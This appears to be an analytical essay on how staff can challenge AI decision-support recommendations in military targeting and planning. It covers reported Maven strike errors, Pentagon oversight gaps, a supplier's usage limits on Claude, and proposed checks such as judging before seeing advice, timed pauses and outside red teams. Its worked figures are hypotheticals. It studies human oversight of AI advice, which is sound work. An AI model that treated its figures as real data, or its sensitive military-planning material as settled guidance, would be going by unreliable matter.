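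During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Talbert writes that the crews trusted automated threat classifications over contradictory human observations, and that this contributed to the shootdowns.

Telling crews to trust the computer would not have prevented the Patriot disasters, and telling them to trust each other would not have prevented the one on the Vincennes. On the Vincennes, someone needed to read the altitude figures aloud and insist that the captain deal with them. At the Patriot batteries, someone needed to take the human observations as seriously as the label on the screen. In both cases the evidence for a good objection was available, but the crews had very little time to use it.

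### What secrecy hides

Outsiders cannot calculate how often Maven's recommendations are wrong. They would need to know how many it made, how many were rejected, and what investigators later found at a representative sample of sites. The public mostly learns about errors that kill many people in places where others can film the result. If 1 per cent of the 13,000 Iranian targets had been mistakes, there would have been 130 errors, and many could have been strikes on empty buildings that nobody reported. There is even less evidence about good recommendations that people wrongly rejected, because a strike that never happened leaves no damage to investigate.

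Reporters also cannot easily establish which AI did what. CSIS names Claude as the source of Maven's language-model features during this period. But International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that Stanley told a court that Grok, xAI's model, had helped deliver more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Both may be true, because the military uses several systems. Stanley's statement was sworn, so it is unlikely to be outright false, but he made it to help defeat a lawsuit against xAI's data centres and had reason to stress Grok's importance. "Helped" could mean that the model ranked the targets or that it summarised reports about them.

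An anonymous official who blames an old database may want to protect the new software, and an anonymous analyst who blames commanders may want to protect other analysts. Anonymous accounts of Minab are credible mainly because they match satellite images that anyone can examine. Outsiders have no similar way to check how long a reviewer looked at a screen, whether he had doubts, or whether he told anyone.

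### Rules and offices

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that can select or engage targets with varying degrees of human involvement but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, not software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. It would therefore apply to a missile that chooses its own target but not to a program that nominates a building for an officer to approve. The laws of war and the ordinary rules for targeting still apply to that officer, but there is no specific requirement for how the software must support his judgement or how much review is enough.

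This gap made more sense when such software was slow and a person assembled most of the case for each strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute the gap to a presumption that decision support preserves human judgement because a person makes the final choice. The Minab reports show that this presumption is too simple, because a person had to approve the target but this did not ensure that anyone had looked at a recent picture of it.

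Newer policy mostly aims to speed up adoption. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June, repeated the one-month target and called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

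There is a good case for some of this. Military purchasing is notoriously slow, and an officer using a two-year-old AI model may get worse advice than a civilian using a current one on a phone. Kane and Chaudhry themselves think many of the barriers should have been removed long ago. A deadline can also force a testing office to decide which checks matter most.

They object that the Pentagon has not built enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. The memorandum makes assurance, meaning evidence that a system is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but it does not name an office to provide it or direct any money to it. In May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight. If each released a new model every three months, testers would receive one about every 11 days. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), by an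 officer who favours much wider use of AI, notes that one Anthropic model solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a task that takes a person ten seconds. This is a good reason to test each model on the actual task.

Hasty testing could defeat the purpose of moving fast. Kane and Chaudhry warn that when nobody has mapped a model's failures, officers learn to distrust it and work around it. They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects.

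Congress has asked for more evaluation of AI models, and section 1533 of the defence law for fiscal year 2026 sets up a team to develop a standard way of assessing them. However, several offices that might raise objections have lost people or independence. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the President's orders. That May he ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to cut its staff by about half, saying this would remove duplication and save money. The Pentagon also moved in 2025 to close the offices that advised commanders on preventing civilian deaths, although Congress had written one of them into law.

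No published evidence shows that these cuts caused the Minab strike. A larger testing office might still have approved Maven and missed one old record, and commanders kept their own lawyers. The loss of civilian-harm specialists is the most relevant to the strike, because part of their work was to find out where civilians were before an attack. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features to prevent civilian harm in their AI tools and so do not get them. The Pentagon now has fewer specialists whose job is to request those features.

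### A supplier's limits as a check

A company that supplies an AI model can also refuse some uses of it. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop these limits and accept "any lawful use". CSIS reports that when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which requires military contractors to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court, with mixed early results.

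The Pentagon had a legitimate concern, since voters do not elect a software company and a commander cannot risk a supplier withdrawing a tool during a battle. Anthropic could reply that a customer who accepts a contract should keep to it, and that the law has few specific rules for these uses. But the limits were a weak check in practice, because the Pentagon cleared other suppliers within months and its technology chief promised that it would never again depend on a single model. Nichols wants units to run models that they control themselves, which would leave the supplier with no say in how they are used.

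The limits also did not apply when the military reportedly continued to use Claude through Maven in Iran, because people approved the strikes and the weapons were therefore not fully autonomous. A supplier can rule out a category of use in advance, but it will rarely have the intelligence needed to tell whether a particular building is a school. The analysts who had access to that intelligence were busy updating the records of missile launchers.

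## Applying the evidence to crisis decisions and strategic planning

Critics of military AI often warn that generals are about to repeat McNamara's mistakes. The comparison has some merit, though it fits strategic plans made over months better than crisis decisions made in hours. Dissenters also need different protections in each setting.

### How far the Vietnam analogy holds

It is still easy to choose the wrong measure. COA-GPT, the US Army's experimental planning tool, adds 10 points to a plan's score for eliminating an enemy force or taking key terrain, and subtracts 10 for losing a friendly unit or having one retreat. It also counts casualties on each side. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, likens the count of enemy losses to the body count. He says only 2 per cent of American commanders in Kinnard's survey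 considered the body count effective.

Suppose one plan destroys nine enemy units and loses six, for a score of 30. Another bypasses the enemy, takes a key bridge, destroys one unit and loses none, for a score of 20. A staff that chose by score would pick the bloodier plan. The designers could fix this in an afternoon by changing the points, whereas MACV would have had to change how it judged its colonels.

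A minister today will also want a single probability, just as Helms insisted on one total for enemy strength in 1967. Officers still depend on their superiors for promotion, so agreeing with a system their commander has praised is the safe choice.

The enemy can also learn what the numbers depend on. American forces used computers to process signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos in their campaign against North Vietnam's supply system. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges this expensive project mildly successful at best and says the enemy easily fooled it.

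Other conditions have changed a great deal.

| | Vietnam | AI decision support | Effect on a dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The CIA argued over enemy strength for most of a year | Advice can arrive in seconds | Less time to find evidence |
| Opacity | Analysts could read the formula behind a hamlet's grade | A trained model may contain no readable rule | Harder to locate a bad assumption |
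| Accuracy | Many officers knew the body counts were poor | Some systems outperform analysts on narrow tasks | Her objections are wrong more often |
| Sharing | MACV and the CIA made separate estimates | One system can serve many offices | Fewer rival estimates, but one correction can reach everyone |
| Records | Historians rely on cables and memories | Software can log what each person saw and when | Easier to prove that someone ignored a warning |

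Accuracy matters most here. A sceptic in 1967 could assume the official count was unreliable and usually be right, but someone who doubts an accurate AI system needs specific evidence that the particular recommendation is wrong.

McNamara's methods also had a narrower purpose than today's AI tools. According to *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions*, a history of his time in office, he designed his budgeting and analysis systems to work out what forces were needed for a strategy that the White House or the State Department had already set. Enthoven's analysts did little work on military operations. AI tools now nominate targets and draft operations plans, and Vietnam offers little guidance on how to contest a recommendation within an hour.

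### Cheaper tests for junior staff

AI could make some dissent easier than it was in the 1960s. Enthoven's staff had to work through written accounts of 56 firefights to challenge the strategy of attrition. With a planning tool, a captain could change one assumption in a colonel's plan, such as whether a bridge survives, and rerun the campaign in a morning without asking the colonel for a team of analysts. Gallitelli says that a human staff usually has time to evaluate only two or three courses of action, while a system like COA-GPT can generate dozens.

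This is a good argument, but when tests are easy to run, unfounded objections are also easy to produce. Suppose the captain tries 20 changes, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of making a sound plan look bad by luck. There is then a 64 per cent chance that at least one will do so (1 − 0.95²⁰). She should therefore report how many changes she tried, and her superiors should ask for that number.

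The captain also needs permission to use the tool to test the colonel's plan. The logs that help an auditor could also let the colonel see who has been testing it. One solution is to let an inspector general read the logs of such tests but keep them from the captain's chain of command.

### A crisis lasting hours

Suppose the adversary from the earlier border crisis mobilises again. At 02:00 a decision-support system estimates an 85 per cent chance that the mobilisation precedes an attack. The air force could bomb the staging areas at 03:00, and government lawyers have advised that a strike would be lawful if an attack is imminent.

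The watch officer immediately orders aircraft out of range and troops into shelters, because these moves do little harm if the alarm is false. The ministry should have agreed in advance which moves the officer can order this way, because some defensive moves could look like preparations for war. The decision whether to strike follows a slower procedure.

| Time | Step | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|
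| 02:00 | Orders protective measures and keeps the 85 per cent figure from the analysts | Watch officer |
| 02:05 | Read the raw reports, then each write down a probability and a reason | Three duty analysts |
| 02:20 | Shows the analysts the system's estimate | Watch officer |
| 02:40 | Objects that no field hospitals have moved, which pauses the strike | Railway analyst |
| 04:40 | Answers the objection in writing | Duty intelligence chief |
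| 05:00 | Decides, with the estimate, objection and answer on one page | Minister |

The ministry has deliberately kept its railway reports out of the system's data, so the 85 per cent figure doesn't reflect the missing hospitals, and the analyst's evidence can change it. Suppose hospitals visibly move before 80 per cent of real attacks but only 10 per cent of exercises, and the system's estimate is otherwise accurate. In 1,000 such crises, the results would be as follows.

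| | Attack coming | Exercise only |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals move | 680 | 15 |
| No hospitals move | 170 | 135 |
| Total | 850 | 150 |

No hospitals move in 305 of the crises, and an attack is coming in 170 of those. Her report therefore lowers the probability of an attack from 85 per cent to about 56 per cent. That is still alarming, and the aircraft should stay dispersed, but it is a much weaker case for starting a war.

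The calculation depends heavily on those rates, which an analyst would have to estimate from a handful of past cases. An adversary who knew that the ministry watched field hospitals could also leave them in their barracks until the last moment. Keeping a good source out of the system makes the system less accurate. Staff can reduce this loss of accuracy by adding the railway reports after the analysts have written down their views, then running the estimate again. If the estimate barely changes, someone should find out why.

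#### What two hours of delay costs

Suppose the minister thinks bombing an army on exercise would do three times as much harm as a timely strike on a real attacker would prevent. Striking immediately in all 1,000 crises would prevent 850 units of harm and cause 450, for a net benefit of 400.

Suppose the ministry always checks for hospitals first and strikes only if they are moving. The two-hour delay reduces the value of each justified strike by a tenth, because some of the enemy's forces have left by then. The strikes then prevent 612 units of harm (680 × 0.9) and cause 45, for a net benefit of 567. The check is worth the delay unless waiting reduces a strike's value by more than about 35 per cent.

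Under this policy, there would be 170 crises in which the ministry held back and the attack came. Some of the people killed would probably have lived if the air force had struck at 03:00. Officials should accept this before they adopt the policy, because after such an attack many people will blame the analyst who objected.

#### The evidence for judging first

The best-tested step is to have analysts record a judgement before they see the system's figure. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to assess the guilt of three defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI system was right about the first two and wrong about the third. People who saw its wrong assessment before judging were less accurate than those who judged first. But those who judged first had not yet seen any advice, so the comparison shows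 only that wrong advice reduced accuracy. It does not show that people who judge first will resist wrong advice afterwards.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, measured that resistance by randomly assigning 160 trainee teachers in China to judge classroom problems either before or after they saw an AI recommendation. Everyone then gave a final answer. When the advice was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high for those who had judged first (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). When the advice was right, their odds were 0.82 times as high (0.60 to 1.13), a difference that could easily be chance but could also be a real loss.

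If a system is usually right, even a small loss of accuracy when people receive correct advice would matter. Suppose people who see the advice first answer correctly 40 per cent of the time when it is misleading and 80 per cent when it is right. Yan's central estimates imply that judging before seeing the advice would raise accuracy by 16 points when the advice is misleading and lower it by about 3 when the advice is right. If every error did equal harm, judging first would therefore reduce harm only when more than about 17 per cent of the advice was wrong. It makes most sense for decisions such as this strike, where following bad advice would be far worse than rejecting good advice.

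Analysts can also become attached to their first answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of adopting the AI's answer, whether or not the AI was right. The analysis covered only 27 people, and the researchers had not planned it in advance. Asking analysts for a probability instead of a yes or no might help them revise their view, but that is a guess.

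The step takes three people 15 minutes. It could become a formality if the system updates its figure every hour, because analysts would make only their first judgement without having seen one. By dawn, they would know roughly what number to write. The ministry could keep one analyst away from the system for the whole shift. Officials may rarely disagree with a machine when they only confirm or change its answer. Agudo and colleagues describe software in Catalonia that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials disagreed with it just 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend.

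#### Pauses, answers and deadlines

The railway analyst's objection pauses the strike because it rests on a fact that someone can check in time and that could change the decision. A colleague who only feels uneasy cannot pause the strike, but his doubt still goes on the minister's page. Otherwise the ministry would repeat the Pentagon's mistake of dismissing anyone who lacked figures. The evidence for this step is the earlier calculation, in which checking objections did better than either ignoring them or treating them as vetoes. Nobody has tried it in a real crisis. The pause would become a formality if staff learned to raise trivial objections to protect themselves from blame, or if commanders made it known that good officers do not use it.

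The duty intelligence chief must answer the dissent because he can order new satellite pictures and did not propose the strike. The American nuclear regulator's panels show that a reasoned reply is possible, though they can take more than a year. Answering also takes much of a senior officer's attention when he has little to spare. If he only writes "noted" and signs, he has not answered the dissent, so the form should require him to state what he checked and what he found.

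If he has not answered by 05:00, the protective measures continue and the strike does not happen unless the minister orders it despite the objection. Officials must choose this default beforehand, because an argument about procedure at 04:55 would favour whoever argues most forcefully. No experiment supports this default. It rests on the judgement that a needless war is harder to undo than a late strike. A crew facing a missile already in flight needs the opposite default. A determined opponent of the strike could also stall until the deadline passes, so the minister must always be able to override the objection.

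### A force plan lasting months

Dissenters can gather more evidence when the deadline is longer, but a plan's sponsors also have more time to wear them down. Suppose a ministry has eight months to decide how to spend $10 billion. An AI model simulates thousands of wars and recommends long-range missiles over air defences and repair crews. The table shows how often the country holds its territory under each plan.

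| Assumption | Missiles | Air defences and repair |
|---|---|---|
| War lasts two weeks | 78% | 70% |
| War lasts two months | 52% | 66% |

The official briefing is based on a short war and gives only the first row. A dissenter who obtains the second row can calculate when the recommendation changes. Missiles are better by 8 points in a short war and worse by 14 in a long one, so they are the better choice only if the chance of a short war is above 14/22, or about 64 per cent. The minister, generals, diplomats and historians can all debate how likely a short war is, even if they don't understand the model or its code.

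Staff should also run a second model that uses different data and includes the adversary's response to the purchase. Enthoven's analysts used much the same method to expose the flaw in a proposed missile defence.

The ministry then pays an outside team to attack the recommendation. At $250,000 per person per year, six people working for six months would cost $750,000, or less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the budget. The ministry should commit the money before anyone knows the model's recommendation, and give the team the raw data. It should also assign team members to argue for different plans, as Eisenhower did in Project Solarium.

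If disagreement remains, the dissenters write two pages that go to the minister with the recommendation and a reply from its sponsors. These pages belong at the front, unlike the caveats in the 1967 estimate of enemy strength, which came later in the document.

| Arrangement | Evidence | Cost | How it could become a ritual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing models and assumptions | Enthoven's office found a hidden assumption this way, but AI models share many errors | Several weeks and a second set of data | Staff change only the assumptions that leave the favourite on top |
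| Funded outside team | Mixed; Solarium gave Eisenhower real alternatives, while Team B made an estimate worse | Three person-years and access to secrets | The team softens its report to win the next contract |
| Attached minority report | INR's footnotes preserved its dissent but rarely changed policy | Possible leaks and impatient readers | Every office adds a routine reservation |
| Later scoring | INR's review of its Vietnam papers shows that a bureau can record its failures | Years of record-keeping | Forecasters choose questions they cannot get wrong |

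#### Scoring the model and the dissenters

Both sides of a dispute over a force plan can test their judgement without waiting for a war by forecasting events that will be settled within a year or two. Suppose the model gives an 85 per cent chance that the adversary will deploy a new missile by next December, and a dissenter gives 40 per cent. The Brier score, a standard measure, squares the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. If the missile does not appear, the model scores 0.72 and the dissenter 0.16. If it does, the model scores 0.02 and the dissenter 0.36.

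A single forecast shows very little about an adviser's accuracy. If one adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent, a ministry would need roughly 290 answers from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference statistically. Few planning offices make that many forecasts in a year, and a ranking published after ten questions would mostly reflect luck.

Scoring a dissenter by how often she is right would also be unfair, because she speaks up mainly when she disagrees with a system that is usually correct. Suppose she files ten objections, gives each a 30 per cent chance of being right, and three are. She would score poorly even though her estimates were accurate. If each objection takes a day to check and a missed error would waste a billion dollars, the ministry should want more such objections.

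The office must score every objection, including those people would rather forget, or it will recreate the bias that makes historical dissenters look wise. It should also keep the scores out of promotion decisions at first. Otherwise staff may object only in safe cases, much as officers in Vietnam changed their behaviour to suit the body count. The office will have to leave some forecasts unscored, because acting on a warning may prevent the predicted attack.

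Records of the model's performance should cover more than accuracy. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* recommends measuring whether a model changes its confidence when new information arrives and whether it detects deception. Planners could test both in a week by adding a true report and a planted false one to the same data.

### Keeping people able to judge

Both procedures fail if the analysts can no longer read a railway report or build an estimate without help. The evidence that AI erodes skill is suggestive but inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the most striking result, from a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, they found growths called adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months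 before its introduction and 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* cites a later prospective trial that found no gain or loss of skill.

Experiments have found short-term effects on other tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) randomly gave some of its 354 participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. Those who had used it did worse on three further problems and gave up more readily. An experiment this short cannot show how years of using a targeting system affect an officer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews this and similar research and cautions that these studies do not establish lasting skill loss.

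Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the US Army's staff school, want officers to learn planning both with and without AI. They argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that repeated deference weakens judgement even when the machine's advice is good, and that officers will sometimes have no access to AI. The second reason alone justifies some practice without AI, since an enemy can jam a network or destroy a data centre. One day a month without AI would take about 5 per cent of an analyst's working time.

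There is little evidence on how much practice would preserve the skill. An office can find out by testing analysts without AI twice a year on old cases with known answers and watching for a decline. The exercise will be useless if analysts know which cases are coming, or if managers choose easy ones to make the office look ready.

### What researchers and officers propose

Most published proposals concern the person using the software more than the person who disagrees with it. CSET recommends that commanders define when and where a unit may use a decision-support system, that operators involved in lethal missions pass an examination, and that units regularly renew their certification. These requirements are sensible, because an operator who doesn't know where a system fails cannot object at the right moment, but passing an examination doesn't necessarily stop an officer from fearing her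 commander.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. They would also require operators to review every AI-generated target at each stage and keep readable records of the system's reasoning. Naming someone would make it harder for everybody to blame the software, but that person would not necessarily have to answer a subordinate who opposes the strike. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day at every stage would also require many more staff or a slower campaign.

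Gallitelli proposes that a system should hand control to a person when its uncertainty passes a set limit. This would help when the system's uncertainty is high, but it would miss mistakes made with high confidence. If the limit were 80 per cent confidence, the 85 per cent estimate in the border crisis would pass without review. He also calls for agreed procedures for conflicts between human and machine assessments, which would be more useful to a dissenter, but he does not spell them out. He suggests permanent teams to attack AI systems to find weaknesses, including corrupted data. In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) proposes reports after each operation and independent boards to investigate every AI failure. A board could protect later dissenters by establishing who had warned whom, but its findings would come too late to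 affect the decision.

| Measure | Main source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing advice | Agudo and colleagues; Yan | Randomised experiments, none with military staff |
| Practise without AI | Ringquist and Thompson | Mixed evidence of skill loss; no trial of the remedy |
| Examine operators and certify units | CSET | Argument from experience with other military systems |
| Name an accountable person and keep records | Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Argument only |
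| Hand uncertain cases to a person | Gallitelli | Argument only; depends on reliable confidence figures |
| Investigate failures independently | Mackiewicz | Argument only |

An untested measure may still be worth adopting, especially if it requires few resources and is easy to reverse. A ministry could introduce the written answer in half of its planning exercises and compare how many planted errors participants catch with and without it. Militaries are well placed to run such a test because, as Kahn points out, they control their users' training and procedures far more closely than a commercial software company can.

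### If the adversary skips the checks

The most serious objection to these checks is that an enemy without them will act first. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) argues that events across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace now move too fast for unaided human thought, and that the advantage is shifting to whoever can coordinate action at computer speed. A force that decides quickly can also limit its opponent's options before the opponent has understood the situation. On this view, a two-hour pause gives the enemy an advantage.

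The objection holds for some decisions. No analyst can usefully contest the interception of a missile that will land in four minutes. People have to dissent earlier, when they set the rules for the defensive system, and afterwards, when they review what it did. Gallitelli likewise accepts that missile defences may act within set limits while a person supervises and keeps a veto.

This argument is much weaker for the decision to start a war. In the border crisis, the check stopped being worthwhile only if waiting two hours reduced the strike's value by more than about 35 per cent. A fast adversary could cause a loss that large, but a planner should have to show that it would. If the aircraft needed until 05:00 to arm and refuel, the check would cause no delay. Annett offers no measurements of how quickly any adversary decides. She also favours direct human control for "commitment-sensitive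 decisions" and wants militaries to measure the quality of decisions, so her argument is compatible with a pause before a strike.

A reputation for speed can be dangerous. If an adversary knows that a ministry will bomb within the hour whenever its system reports 85 per cent, it can stage a mobilisation to provoke an attack and then claim to be the victim. Two governments with equally fast systems might each mistake the other's precautions for preparations for war. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes modern militaries as trading deliberation for speed, which in these cases is a bad trade even for a government that cares only about winning.

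Saving time is a weak reason to limit dissent in force planning. Major weapons often take a decade to design and build, so a ministry that saves a month by skipping the outside team will have them only about 1 per cent sooner. If it chose the wrong weapons, it may have to keep them for 30 years.
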